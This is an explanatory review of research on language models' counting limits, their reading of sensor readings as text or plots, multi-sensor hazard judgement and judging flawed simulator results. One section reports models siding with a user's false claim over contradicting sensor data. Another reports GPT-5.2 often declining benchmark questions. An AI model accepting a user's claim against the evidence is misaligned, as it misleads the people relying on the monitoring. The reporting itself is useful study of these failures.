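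The format of the list also affects the result. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 items separated by commas, 42 separated by spaces and only 19 separated by section signs (§). The same model could therefore count worse on a log exported with spaces between the values instead of commas. Still, when Dai and Fan compared 16 models on 11 formats, the model explained about three quarters of the variation and the format only 6%.

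### What happens past the limit

In the May test, models that had passed their limit often jumped to round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far away. In the revised test, a typical model went from more than 80% correct to less than 20% over a stretch of about a tenth of its capacity, or about 30 items for a model with a capacity of 300.

Some wrong answers were harder to spot than round numbers. When lists exceeded Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit, 32 of its 47 errors were exactly 100 too low. For example, it might answer 197 for a list of 297, which looks like a careful count. The last digit of its answers was usually still correct.

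Reasoning did not help much. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

To find out why counting fails, Dai and Fan examined Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model made its first mistake at 27 items, then answered 60, and later 100, for lists of many different lengths. While it counted correctly, its internal values moved a little further in one direction with each extra item, so the researchers could read the count from those values. This pattern disappeared past the point where counting failed.

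The researchers also copied internal values from one run into another. In a run with 10 items, replacing the values at the item positions with values from a run of a different length changed the answer around layer 31 of 62. Replacing the values at the last token before the answer changed it only around layer 51. The model therefore seems to build up the count across the items in its middle layers and pass it to the final token just before answering. In 40 trials with lists that were too long, the researchers also shifted the internal values to where the correct count should have put them, but this did not reliably correct the answers.

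Dai and Fan concluded in May that models count with a limited number of internal states, much as people count on their fingers, and lose the count once these states run out. The revised paper changes this account. In the early layers of all six open models it examined, a weaker signal of the count kept rising past the limit. By the last layer, the signal fell as the true count rose. So these models still had some information about the length of the list but did not turn it into an exact answer.

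Giving a model a second task at the same time can reduce its capacity, though the evidence is thin. In the May paper, GPT-5.4 mini made larger counting errors when it also had to answer a reasoning or coding question. For the revised paper, Dai and Fan tested two other models and ran each combination of tasks five times. Most of the effects they had found in single runs disappeared. The clearest remaining effect was in Claude Sonnet 5, whose capacity fell by a third when it also had to follow a chain of links.

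### Can models follow a counting rule?

The May paper states that "all LLMs are incapable of basic counting" and that they cannot reliably carry out simple learned rules. The test does not support so strong a claim, because of what the models had to count and how they had to answer.

The instructions discouraged models from writing out their working. *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, Dai and Fan's supplement to the May paper, gives the exact wording: "Return only one integer with no words, punctuation, or explanation." Models also could not use tools, so a model without reasoning tokens had to produce the number at once, like a person trying to count a page of identical letters at a glance.

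Some models counted step by step even though the instructions told them not to. The supplement lists 266 such replies as format failures, although the scoring still used the final number in each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted this way most often. Its capacity in the revised test was at least 320, but when Dai and Fan limited replies to 128 tokens in a separate experiment, it fell to between 39 and 65 because the limit cut the model off while it was still counting. At least part of its high score therefore came from writing out the count.

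Models with reasoning tokens could write out their working but still lost count. The supplement prints an example in which DeepSeek R1 receives 96 items, writes a numbered list from "1. a" to "96. a" and gives the correct answer. But 96 had already appeared in its reasoning before the list began, so the model may have stopped there because it already had that answer, not because it had reached the end of the items.

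When a model counts identical items by writing a numbered list, an entry such as "47. a" doesn't show which "a" in the prompt it has reached. The model can keep numbering past the end of the real list or stop too early at a round number. Dai and Fan studied 697 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 247 of them, the model counted a list it had written itself instead of the one in the prompt. In another 140, it kept checking its answer until it ran out of tokens. In one trace, the model counted to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual list.

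Two of three models did much better when the items differed from one another. In another experiment, Dai and Fan gave the models a starting value and a list of amounts to add or subtract, much like a log of changes in a tank's level. Claude Sonnet 5, which could count only 89 identical letters, kept a correct running total through 320 changes, the longest list in the experiment. GPT-5.6 Terra, which could count 115 letters, was right 95% of the time over the same range. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept a correct total through 276 changes, fewer than the 352 letters it could count.

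These models can follow a rule through hundreds of steps if they can write down each result and find the next item. The revised paper attributes the limit to running values that a model cannot connect to a particular place in the input. It no longer says that models are incapable of basic counting.

Sensor readings often contain long runs of the same value. A broken pressure sensor may report 2.41 bar for an hour, or an alarm column may contain thousands of zeros. If the prompt contains only the values, a model can easily misjudge how long the run is. Readings usually have timestamps, though, which mark the model's place. The model can then work out the length from the first and last lines of the run. At one reading per second, a fault from 14:20:00 to 15:19:59 contains 3,600 readings, provided no lines are missing.

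Even when the items differ, counting is difficult if the model must check each one and answer with a single number. The supplement describes a test in which each record contains a key and a nested list of codes, and the model must count the records whose key matches the innermost code. This is similar to counting the log lines that show a temperature above 80 degrees and a closed valve. GPT-5.4 could count 416 matches within the 5% tolerance. Seven other OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, failed at the starting level of about 32.

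How accurately a model counts can also depend on what it is counting. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found that accuracy varied by more than 40% between kinds of items under otherwise identical conditions. Differences in tokenisation, list length and how well the models recognised the items did not explain the gap. The pattern also changed unpredictably after further training on unrelated data. So a model that counts one kind of log entry accurately may fail on another, and an update could change which kinds it gets wrong.

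Models also lose track when they copy a long run of identical items. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the list of letters exactly into a tool. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this correctly up to 420 items. Beyond that, it dropped whole blocks, leaving its copies 50 to 200 items short. Claude Sonnet 5 was accurate up to 448 items, then repeated material, adding up to 475 extra items. A model that copies readings from a stuck sensor into a program could therefore enter the wrong data, making the total wrong even if the program adds correctly. Passing the program the name of the file instead avoids this.

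### Longer texts and more complex questions

People more often want to know how many alarms of each type a plant had, or whether faults became more common after a repair, than how many identical letters a text contains. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on questions of this kind about long texts. In one half of the benchmark, each input combines many short texts, such as text messages and news headlines, each with a date and a user ID.

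The model has to sort the texts into categories and then answer questions about the totals, such as which category is most common, how many texts one user wrote in a category, or whether a category became more common after a certain date. Each text is easy to classify, but the task is hard because nearly all of them affect the answer. A 128,000-token input can contain about 3,000 short questions of 39 tokens each.

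When the answer is a number, the benchmark gives partial credit:

score = 0.75^|answer − correct value|

A count that is off by one scores 0.75, one that is off by five scores 0.24 and one that is off by ten scores 0.06. Other answers must match exactly. The average scores, out of 100, fall as the input gets longer:

| Model | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
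| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro's input limit does not explain its decline, because 128,000 tokens is about an eighth of its context window. The results do not cover models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which may score much higher. The results are therefore better evidence of how length affects a model than of how well today's best models do.

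Bertsch and colleagues also tested whether mistakes in classifying the texts caused the decline. They gave four models the correct category for every text, so the models only had to find and count the relevant ones. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the relevant items and combining them.

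GPT-5.2, by contrast, scored low because it often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. Across all the questions, GPT-5 answered about 37% correctly and 46% incorrectly, and GPT-5.2 answered about 17% correctly and 15% incorrectly. GPT-5 scores higher on the benchmark, but someone reading an instrument log might prefer GPT-5.2, because a refusal is easier to notice than a wrong count.

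Another reason Gemini 3 Pro sometimes gave no answer is that it used up all its output tokens on reasoning, which happened in 45% of cases at 256,000 tokens. GPT-5 nano did better on its high reasoning setting than on its low one for shorter inputs, but there was little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a model can list every item and its category when the input is short, but runs out of room when it is long.

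The other half of the benchmark uses transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many dice rolls there were in an episode. Fans of the show had already counted these by hand. As the input grew from 55,000 to 175,000 tokens, scores also fell, from 64.7 to 54.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58.7 to 36.5 for GPT-5, so the decline is not limited to artificial lists.

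### Keeping the tally outside the network

The network has no reliable place to store a tally, so Song and colleagues added one in a system they described in July 2026. While the model reads the text, a separate component picks out the relevant records and uses them to update a small table of numbers kept alongside the model. At the end, the component converts the table into an estimate and adds it to the model's input, leaving the model itself unchanged.

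The table uses HyperLogLog, which estimates how many different names, such as user IDs or error codes, have appeared. A hash function turns each name into a string of bits that looks random but is always the same for that name. Some of the bits choose one of 2,048 slots. The method then finds the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits, and the slot keeps the largest position it has received. The first 1 is in tenth place for only about one name in 1,000, so large values suggest that many different names have appeared. A repeated name produces the same bits, so it changes nothing.

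The table takes up 2 kilobytes however long the text is. With a million records, its estimates of the number of distinct items were off by 1.6% on average. The work is also easy to split up, because two tables can be combined by keeping the larger value in each slot. Combining tables from 256 separate pieces of a text gave exactly the same estimate as a single pass.

Song and colleagues then tested whether models could use these estimates to answer questions. On 3,969 tasks, Gemma 4 31B got 99.2% right with the estimates and 100% with exact figures. On a smaller set of 174 tasks, the estimates raised its score by 56.3 percentage points compared with reading the full text. It also got 99.3% right on 1,200 tasks taken from the first half of *OOLONG*. These results depend on the separate component identifying the right records. The method also assumes that each record has a clear name or code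 to hash, which free-form notes in a maintenance log may lack.

HyperLogLog is also of limited use for measurements, because it estimates how many different values appear, not their sum. A plant operator could use it to estimate how many different error codes a pump produced in a year. But if a detector reports 104 a thousand times, HyperLogLog counts the value 104 only once. The physicist with the radioactive sample needs a sum, which an ordinary program can compute with only two variables, one for the total and one for its place in the list.

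## How well do models interpret sensor signals shown as text or as plots?

Many questions about measurements, such as whether a heartbeat is irregular or whether a vibration trace suggests a worn bearing, have no fixed procedure for answering them. People usually answer such questions by looking at a chart. A language model can try to answer them from a plot, or from the numbers as text, without running code.

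In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best models recognised broad patterns such as trends and cycles about 85% of the time. They did much worse at forecasting and at questions that take several steps. Small models tended to accept a user's claim even when the readings contradicted it.

### What text and plots keep

A signal written as text keeps every digit, but its shape is hard to see. Liu, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *A Picture is Worth A Thousand Numbers*, asked four models which features they would look for in various signals. The models mostly chose sensible features, but most of these were hard to extract from a list of numbers.

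Doctors reading an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, check an interval that normally lasts 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, or 36 to 60 numbers if the device takes 300 readings a second. A model that receives only the numbers has to find where two small waves begin and count the values between them, and models easily lose count. With motion sensors, if a prompt lists all the x-axis readings, then all the y, then all the z, values from the same instant end up thousands of tokens apart.

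A plot shows all of this at once, but the model has to estimate values from the heights of the points. If the twenty Geiger readings were plotted on a chart 400 pixels high, with an axis from 0 to 500, each pixel would represent 1.25 counts. A model that placed each of the ten later points three pixels too low would underestimate their total by about 38 counts, and would estimate the rise after 14:00 as 1.9 standard deviations instead of 2.3.

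Liu and colleagues built a set of tests called TimerBed to find out how much the choice matters. It has six tasks:

- detecting whale calls in underwater recordings
- classifying lightning events from satellite data
- diagnosing heart rhythms
- diagnosing nerve and muscle disease
- recognising activities such as walking from phone sensors
- telling desktop computers from laptops by their electricity use

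Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and two open models with 72 billion parameters. When the models received the numbers as text, their accuracy was often close to random guessing and sometimes worse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped a little. Adding solved examples usually lowered the scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the length of the prompts, since each example adds another long series.

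The alternative, VL-Time, works in two steps. Acting as an expert in the field, the model first plans how to plot the data and what to look for. It then answers from the plot, using that guidance. Accuracy rose by an average of 140%, and token use fell by 99%. The accuracy gain is relative, so a 140% gain would take a model from 25% to 60%, which is less dramatic than it sounds when the starting accuracy is near chance. With a few solved examples, VL-Time also beat all eight specialised models on the four tasks where experts had labelled the signals by their features. On the other two tasks, it beat only some of them.

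VL-Time introduced pictures and guidance together, so part of the gain may come from the guidance. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

### Text against plots in later models

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TSRBench*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found a much smaller difference. They tested more than 30 models on 4,125 problems from 14 fields. The problems cover 15 tasks in four groups:

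- Perception covers trends, noise, anomalies and comparisons between series.
- Reasoning includes calculating from the values, putting events in order and working out what caused a change.
- Prediction covers future values and future events.
- Decision-making asks for the best action, for instance which of several operating procedures would give the best result.

GPT-5 and two smaller OpenAI models received the same problems as text, as line charts and as both. These are some of GPT-5's scores, as the percentage of problems it got right:

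| Task | Text | Plot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising patterns | 75.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Judging noise | 62.1 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Finding anomalies | 61.2 | 69.8 | 61.2 |
| Calculating from the values | 72.2 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Finding which series affects which | 55.3 | 37.0 | 50.3 |
| Forecasting values | 37.8 | 38.8 | 37.8 |
| Choosing the best procedure | 32.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 |
| All 15 tasks | 55.5 | 52.4 | 55.6 |

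Plots were better for tasks that depend on a signal's overall look, and text for tasks that need exact values. Giving the model both formats raised the total score by only 0.1 points over text alone. In anomaly detection, adding the text eliminated the plot's advantage.

The small gain from giving models both text and plots is surprising because the two forms led to correct answers on different problems. Yu and colleagues found that the models solved many problems in at least one form but relatively few in both. When they received both forms together, they mostly solved problems they had solved from one. The researchers conclude that current models fail to combine the two kinds of information. Part of the difference between the forms is probably luck, though, because a model is more likely to solve a problem in two attempts than in one. Comparing one attempt from each form with two separate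 attempts from text would show how much of the difference is luck.

Chart resolution also mattered. Charts at 100 pixels per inch gave better results than charts at 10 or 50, which lose detail, and charts at 200 or 400. Adding the numbers as text made up for some of the loss at low resolution.

Yu and colleagues found that larger models were better at perception and reasoning but not at prediction. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if every larger model beats every smaller one and close to 0 if size makes no difference.

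| Group of tasks | Models given text | Models given plots |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Prediction | −0.24 | −0.26 |
| Decision-making | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Neither prediction figure differs significantly from zero. In forecasting, Qwen3 8B scored 46.7%, while Qwen3 235B, which has about 29 times as many parameters, scored 29.0%. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that understanding a series and forecasting it are separate skills. But the forecasting questions are multiple choice, and an 8-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-5 on them by nine points, so they may reward something other than forecasting skill, such as a preference for a certain kind of option.

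GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so its scores may understate what it can do. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 46.9% to 54.1% at its high setting, and its score for finding which series affects which rose from 36.3% to 69.0%. When the researchers switched reasoning off in GPT-5 and two Qwen models, perception scores stayed roughly steady, but scores in the other three groups fell sharply. A fast, cheap setting is probably enough for checking whether a curve is rising, but a higher setting is worth the extra time and money for questions about causes.

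### Questions about part of a series

Reports often quote simple facts about a stretch of data, such as the highest reading last week. *Evaluating LLMs’ Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation* (Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 18 tasks of this kind, using 2,360 series such as crime rates and national debt by year. The models received the numbers as text and had to answer with only a number. For averages, sums and other calculations, the test accepted answers within 5% of the correct value. The table compares GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

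| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value in the whole series | 100% | 100% |
| Highest value within given years | 76% | 97% |
| Sum of the whole series | 50% | 100% |
| Sum within given years | 48% | 90% |
| Average of the whole series | 74% | 100% |
| Average within given years | 30% | 23% |
| Difference between two years | 79% | 97% |
| Next value by linear regression | 26% | 56% |

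When a question covers only certain years, the model must first find where those years start and end. In the Geiger example, the highest count before 14:00 is 441, but a model that ignores the limit would answer 462, the highest count overall. GPT-4o had to answer without writing out any working, which probably explains much of its drop from 100% to 76%. With reasoning tokens, o1 lost only three points.

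The result for averages within given years is hard to believe. An average is just the sum divided by the number of years, yet o1 got 90% of the sums right and 23% of the averages. Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, got 3% of the sums right and 30% of the averages. The reference answers or the scoring for the averages are probably wrong, so these results are weak evidence of any model's ability.

Arai and colleagues show that, on the tasks that seem sound, a reasoning model in 2025 could already answer most simple questions about short series. Forecasting was the clear exception, even though the instructions specified the method.

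### Do models reason about a signal or take shortcuts?

Medical recordings are a harder test because they are often long and their meaning depends on physiology. *HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 110 tasks with real health data, including sleep recordings, blood glucose, vital signs during surgery and coughs. The models wrote code to read the files, so most of their mistakes came from misinterpreting the data rather than misreading digits.

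The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.69 out of 1 overall, and a simple baseline scored 0.61. That comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because the baseline has a perfect score on tasks that only require calculating a statistic or extracting a feature. The tasks that require interpretation give a clearer picture:

| Task | Simple baseline | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Specialised models |
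|---|---|---|---|
| Finding when an event happened | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Classifying a physiological state, such as a sleep stage | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Inferring something about the person, such as a disease | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Analysing changes across several visits | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

The comparison is rough because the specialised models' scores come from published work on a subset of 32 tasks, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Models' scores on general reasoning tests also barely predicted their scores on these tasks.

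Li and colleagues conclude that models rely on simple shortcuts. When asked to fill a gap in a signal or forecast it, the models usually copied an earlier stretch and added noise, drew a straight line, or used an average or a regression. A straight line is reasonable for a short gap, but if a glucose sensor drops out from 12:30 to 14:00, it will leave out the rise after lunch.

Models did better when a task came with a clear rule, such as a blood pressure cut-off of 65 for hypotension (low blood pressure), or fitted common knowledge, such as people moving less during the COVID pandemic. Without such a rule, they were often close to guessing when they had to infer something about a person. Extra signals often didn't help, as models sometimes ignored them and were sometimes distracted by them.

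Li and colleagues found the evidence for shortcuts by reading what the models did rather than by scoring it. They say they have no reliable way yet to grade the intermediate steps. Still, the code shows which method a model used, and the low scores are consistent with their interpretation.

HEARTS also compared text, plots and file access on ten tasks with fewer than 1,000 readings, using Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. Text and file access scored nearly the same, and plots scored lower. Liu and colleagues found the opposite, probably because TimerBed requires categories that depend on shape, often in series of more than 1,000 readings, while many HEARTS tasks require numbers and the series in this comparison were short. A plot is therefore a good choice for questions about the shape of a long signal, while text is better for questions about values in a short series.

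### Several sensors, each below its limit

A monitoring system may also have to judge several sensors together. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models 60 invented scenarios with sensor readings and their safety limits. In 20 scenarios, one sensor exceeded its limit by 1% to 400%. In another 20, several sensors were high but all below their limits. In the last 20, the models had to identify the type of hazard, such as a carbon monoxide leak or a fire. Each scenario came as a table and as prose, and every model answered each version three times, for a total of 1,800 calls.

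For air pollutants, Iqbal based the expected answers on a formula from US workplace rules. It divides each concentration C by its limit L and adds up the results:

E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

If E is above 1, the mixture is too concentrated even if every substance is below its own limit. In one example, carbon monoxide is at 56 parts per million (ppm) with a limit of 70, carbon dioxide at 1,640 ppm with a limit of 2,000, fine dust at 44 micrograms per cubic metre with a limit of 55, and organic vapours at 810 parts per billion with a limit of 1,000. Each is at about 80% of its limit, so E is 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23.

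Iqbal reports that the models listed each sensor as within its safe range and concluded that the environment was safe, with few or no warnings. The same models almost always noticed when one sensor was over its limit. The scores, from 0 to 1, show the range across the five models:

| What the model had to do | One sensor over its limit | Several sensors high but below their limits |
|---|---|---|
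| Compare each reading with its limit | 0.975 to 1.000 | 0.000 to 0.292 |
| Judge whether precautions are needed | 0.017 to 0.242 | 0.000 to 0.208 |
| Recommend the right action | 0.076 to 0.769 | 0.000 to 0.592 |

These scores are less convincing than the description. When every reading is below its limit, a correct comparison only has to say so, and Iqbal writes that the models did. Yet none scored above 0.292 on these comparisons, which suggests that the scoring program rejected correct answers. An earlier repair to the program had changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on them from 1.000 to 0.000. Iqbal did check 30 responses by hand, and the results agreed with the program's.

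Scores for judging precautions were low even when one sensor was clearly over its limit, because the scoring gave little credit to answers that stated the verdict and the reason in separate sentences. Low scores therefore aren't evidence of a weakness specific to combinations of sensors. The scores for recommended actions are more informative. DeepSeek's fell only from 0.764 to 0.592, so it still recommended many of the expected precautions, while Gemini's fell from 0.769 to 0.167.

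The reference answers have problems too. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires US employers to calculate a combined exposure for mixtures of air contaminants, but OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, explains in its technical manual that the formula is for substances that affect the same organ or body system. Carbon monoxide keeps the blood from carrying oxygen, while fine dust mainly harms the lungs and heart, so adding their ratios is hard to justify. An E of 3.23 therefore doesn't mean the air is at three times a legal limit.

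The limits are also questionable. Iqbal says the US research institute NIOSH considers 70 ppm of carbon monoxide immediately dangerous to life or health, but NIOSH's figure is 1,200 ppm. OSHA's limit for a full working day is 50 ppm, so a reading of 56 ppm would justify a warning on its own if it lasted all day. The models went wrong partly because they used the limit in the prompt.

A careful person would probably still open a window if four readings were at 80% of their limits, so it is reasonable to expect a precaution even though the formula doesn't prove that one is needed. The study is best read as a warning that a model asked to compare each reading with its limit may stop there and never consider the combination. The arithmetic is easy, so this is a failure to choose the right calculation.

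The five models are also old and well behind the current leaders. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, came out in 2024. Newer models may well give the warnings these left out.

### When the user contradicts the sensor

In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) tested whether models follow sensor data or the user when the two conflict. For example, a smartwatch may record motion that looks like walking while its owner says, "I'm sitting at my desk working." The researchers built 252 test cases in which the sensor data supported the correct answer and the user claimed something else. Four open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters chose among four answers.

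The sensor data came in three forms. The motion data were 14 statistics with labels such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801". The smart-home data were event logs that named rooms, and the health data gave each reading beside the person's normal value, such as a resting heart rate of 95 with a baseline of 65. The table shows the range across the four models:

| Sensor data | Cases | Followed the sensor | Followed the user |
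|---|---|---|---|
| Motion statistics | 144 | 0% to 1.6% | 90% to 100% |
| Smart-home event logs | 48 | 8% to 38% | 63% to 92% |
| Health readings with baselines | 60 | 5% to 55% | 0% to 15% |

Zhang and colleagues call this pattern authority inversion. The easier the data were to interpret as text, the less often the models followed the user. Even with the health readings, two models mostly chose an answer that neither the sensor nor the user supported. The largest model did no better than the smallest on motion data, but it followed the smart-home logs far more often than the others did.

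Training models to be agreeable can't fully explain why they often side with users. One of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, was a base model, trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or please people. It still followed the user in at least 90% of the motion cases.

A simpler explanation is that the models couldn't interpret the motion data. When Zhang and colleagues gave two of the models the sensor data without any user claim, the models got only 28.6% and 40.5% of the answers right across all the data, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. A person who saw "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801" next to "I'm sitting at my desk" would probably also rely on the sentence.

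An analysis of the models' internal values supports the same conclusion. The researchers measured what share of the change caused by each piece of information was in a direction that could affect the choice of answer. The share was 0.03 to 0.08 for motion data, close to the 0.03 expected by chance in the model with the most internal dimensions, and 0.07 to 0.17 for the user's claims. The motion data changed the internal values, but mostly in ways that made no difference to the answer.

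Zhang and colleagues then shifted the models' internal values towards the correct answer, which corrected 80.2% of the wrong choices. Random shifts of the same size corrected none. This result confirms their account of how the last layer picks an answer, but it does not show that the models had understood the readings, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction of the shift.

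Their practical remedy weakens the influence of the user's claim in certain layers. It raised accuracy on motion data from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%, which is about what guessing would give, so it mainly stopped the models from following the user but did not make them follow the sensor. It also lowered accuracy when the user's claim did not conflict with the sensor data. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or describing the sensor data in words helped less on the motion data.

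The models answered with a single letter and had no room to reason. The study did not include larger models with reasoning tokens, which could behave differently. The user can also be right, since sensors drift and fail, and a person's own account is the better source for pain or tiredness. A system that combines sensor data with user reports therefore needs an explicit rule for which source takes priority. Without one, the format of the data may determine which source the model follows.

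### Replacing readings with labels

If models struggle to interpret raw readings, a program can first compare the readings with their limits and put the result in the prompt. In *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing*, Varol, Kołodziej and colleagues (2026) tested this with yes/no questions about air quality and comfort, such as whether the air was good enough to work in. They used data from three rooms at a Finnish university and from outdoor stations in Helsinki, Katowice and Warsaw.

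Every prompt listed the limits. The raw version added only the readings. The labelled version described each reading in a sentence, for instance that it exceeded its upper limit by a certain percentage. The summary version also included an overall verdict, such as "Air quality safety status: unsafe". Varol and colleagues compared five small models that run on a laptop with five larger models that run in the cloud, including GPT-5.4. These are their average scores when they answered directly:

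| Models and data | Raw readings | With labels | With labels and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, indoor | 50.9% | 71.5% | 81.7% |
| Small models, outdoor | 63.7% | 80.4% | 89.3% |
| Cloud models, indoor | 74.5% | 74.3% | 88.6% |
| Cloud models, outdoor | 90.3% | 89.7% | 94.8% |

With raw indoor readings, the small models did no better than chance. Labels raised their scores by about 21 points indoors and 17 points outdoors but did not help the cloud models, which could presumably already compare a reading with a limit. The summary helped both groups. With it, Phi-4 Mini reached 97.4% on the indoor questions, close to the best cloud model's 99.2%, and a small model needed about 0.2 seconds per answer.

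The summary helps so much because it nearly states the answer. Varol and colleagues generated the correct answers from the same limits as the labels, so a model given the label "unsafe" mostly had to match it to the question. The indoor scores may also reflect unclear questions, since GPT-5.4 averaged 68.8% on them across the three versions, below the 75.1% of Granite 4.1 3B, a far smaller model.

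Labels help much less when they don't match the question. Yu and colleagues added calculated features, including averages, trends, turning points and outliers, to the TSRBench prompts. The total scores of the three OpenAI models rose by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. A label is useful when someone knows in advance what the user will ask and can calculate exactly that.

Labels also discard information. A bearing that warms from 60 to 79 degrees over a week, with a limit of 80, is labeled "within range" every day. In Iqbal's example, all four pollutants would get the same label and the summary would be "safe", although each was at about 80% of its limit. The prompts that Varol and colleagues used kept the readings next to the labels, so a model could still detect how close they were to the limits, which it couldn't do from the labels alone. A label can also be wrong because the limit is wrong. At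 56 ppm of carbon monoxide, a program with a limit of 70 would report that the air is safe, but one with OSHA's limit of 50 would not.

For questions this simple, the program that writes the summary has already computed the answer, and the model only has to put it into words. Even with the summary in the prompt, the small models answered 18% of the indoor questions incorrectly.

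## What goes wrong when the numbers come from a simulator?

Unlike a sensor, which responds to something in the world, a simulator solves equations that somebody chose. Repeated readings from a Geiger counter vary, and the variation gives an idea of how far off each one may be. Most simulators print the same digits every time they run with the same inputs, so repeating a run doesn't show how large its error is. They can also print more digits than are accurate, such as a peak temperature of 1143.7 K when even the second digit is wrong.

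Such errors have four common sources:

- The equations may leave something out. A simulation of a furnace part that ignores heat radiation will usually make the part too hot.
- The simulator divides space into cells and time into steps. If the cells are too large, they smooth out a sharp peak.
- An input may have the wrong unit. Steel conducts heat at about 50 watts per metre and kelvin, or 0.5 watts per centimetre and kelvin. Someone who enters 0.5 where the program expects 50 gives the steel roughly the conductivity of brick.
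- Many simulators approach the solution through repeated corrections, and a run may stop too early.

The residual only helps with the last of these.

### Checking a result on three grids

Engineers look for grid errors by running the same simulation with smaller and smaller cells. Here are invented results for the peak temperature in a metal part:

| Cell size | Peak temperature | Change from the previous grid | Residual |
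|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 1123.7 K | – | 3.1e-07 |
| 1 mm | 1139.7 K | 16.0 K | 2.8e-07 |
| 0.5 mm | 1143.7 K | 4.0 K | 3.2e-07 |

All three residuals are tiny, so each run solved its own equations well. Yet the coarsest grid gives a temperature 20 K below the finest one. Halving the cells made the change four times smaller, which is what engineers expect from a method whose error grows with the square of the cell size. If the pattern continues, the next changes will be 1.0 K, 0.25 K and so on, and they add up to 4.0 ÷ 3:

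estimated true solution = 1143.7 + 4.0 ÷ (4 − 1) = 1145.0 K

This method is called Richardson extrapolation. If the finest grid had given 1155.7 K, another jump of 16 K, the results would not be converging and the estimate would be useless.

Suppose the metal becomes too weak above 1,130 K. A language model that receives only the first row could read every digit correctly, note the small residual and wrongly report that the part is safe. Even with all three rows, it could not detect a wrong unit or a missing equation. If the simulation used the conductivity of brick instead of the metal's, the results could converge just as well, but to the wrong temperature.

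### Does the flaw change the decision?

Every simulator simplifies, so its users have to judge whether a simplification matters for their decision. An error of 20 K matters if the limit is 1,130 K but not if it is 1,300 K. In *SIRIS* (November 2026), Hwang, Cho and colleagues tested whether language models can make this judgement.

Their simulator predicts how quickly a group of computers would answer requests to a language model. For each problem, it compares four designs and recommends the one with the shortest delay, meaning the time within which 95% of requests finish or, in some problems, begin to receive an answer. The researchers altered one calculation in the simulator, then looked for two workloads for which the altered version recommended the same design but the original recommended that design for only one.

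In one pair of designs, only one design transfers work between graphics processors (GPUs). All transfers leaving a GPU share one network connection, so they sometimes have to queue. The altered simulator gave every pair of GPUs its own link, which made transfers look faster than they are.

| Predicted delay | Workload A | Workload B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand work to the least busy GPU, altered simulator | 2.83 s | 1.65 s |
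| Hand work to the least busy GPU, original simulator | 3.03 s | 2.06 s |
| Keep work where it is, both simulators | 3.47 s | 1.82 s |

The altered simulator leaves out a queue and recommends handing work over in both cases. The queue adds 0.20 seconds on workload A, where handing over is still the best choice, and 0.41 seconds on workload B, where it is not. A model that always follows the recommendation gets exactly one problem in each pair right, and a model that always rejects it gets at most one right.

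Hwang and colleagues built 29 such pairs from seven alterations and gave them to thirteen GPT, Grok and Gemini models, three times each. In one of three conditions, the models received only a description of the problem. In the other two, they also received the files of either the original or the altered simulator, including its code, settings and predictions. Nobody told them that anything had changed, and they could read the code but not run it. After their first answer, a second message asked them to review that answer and name any limitation of the simulator that mattered.

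With only the description, the models chose the best design 20% to 37% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the original simulator, they scored 90% to 100%. The altered simulator separated them much more clearly:

| Model | Right when the recommendation held | Right when it no longer held | Average | Both problems right, out of 87 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% | 95% | 79 |
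| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% | 86% | 65 |
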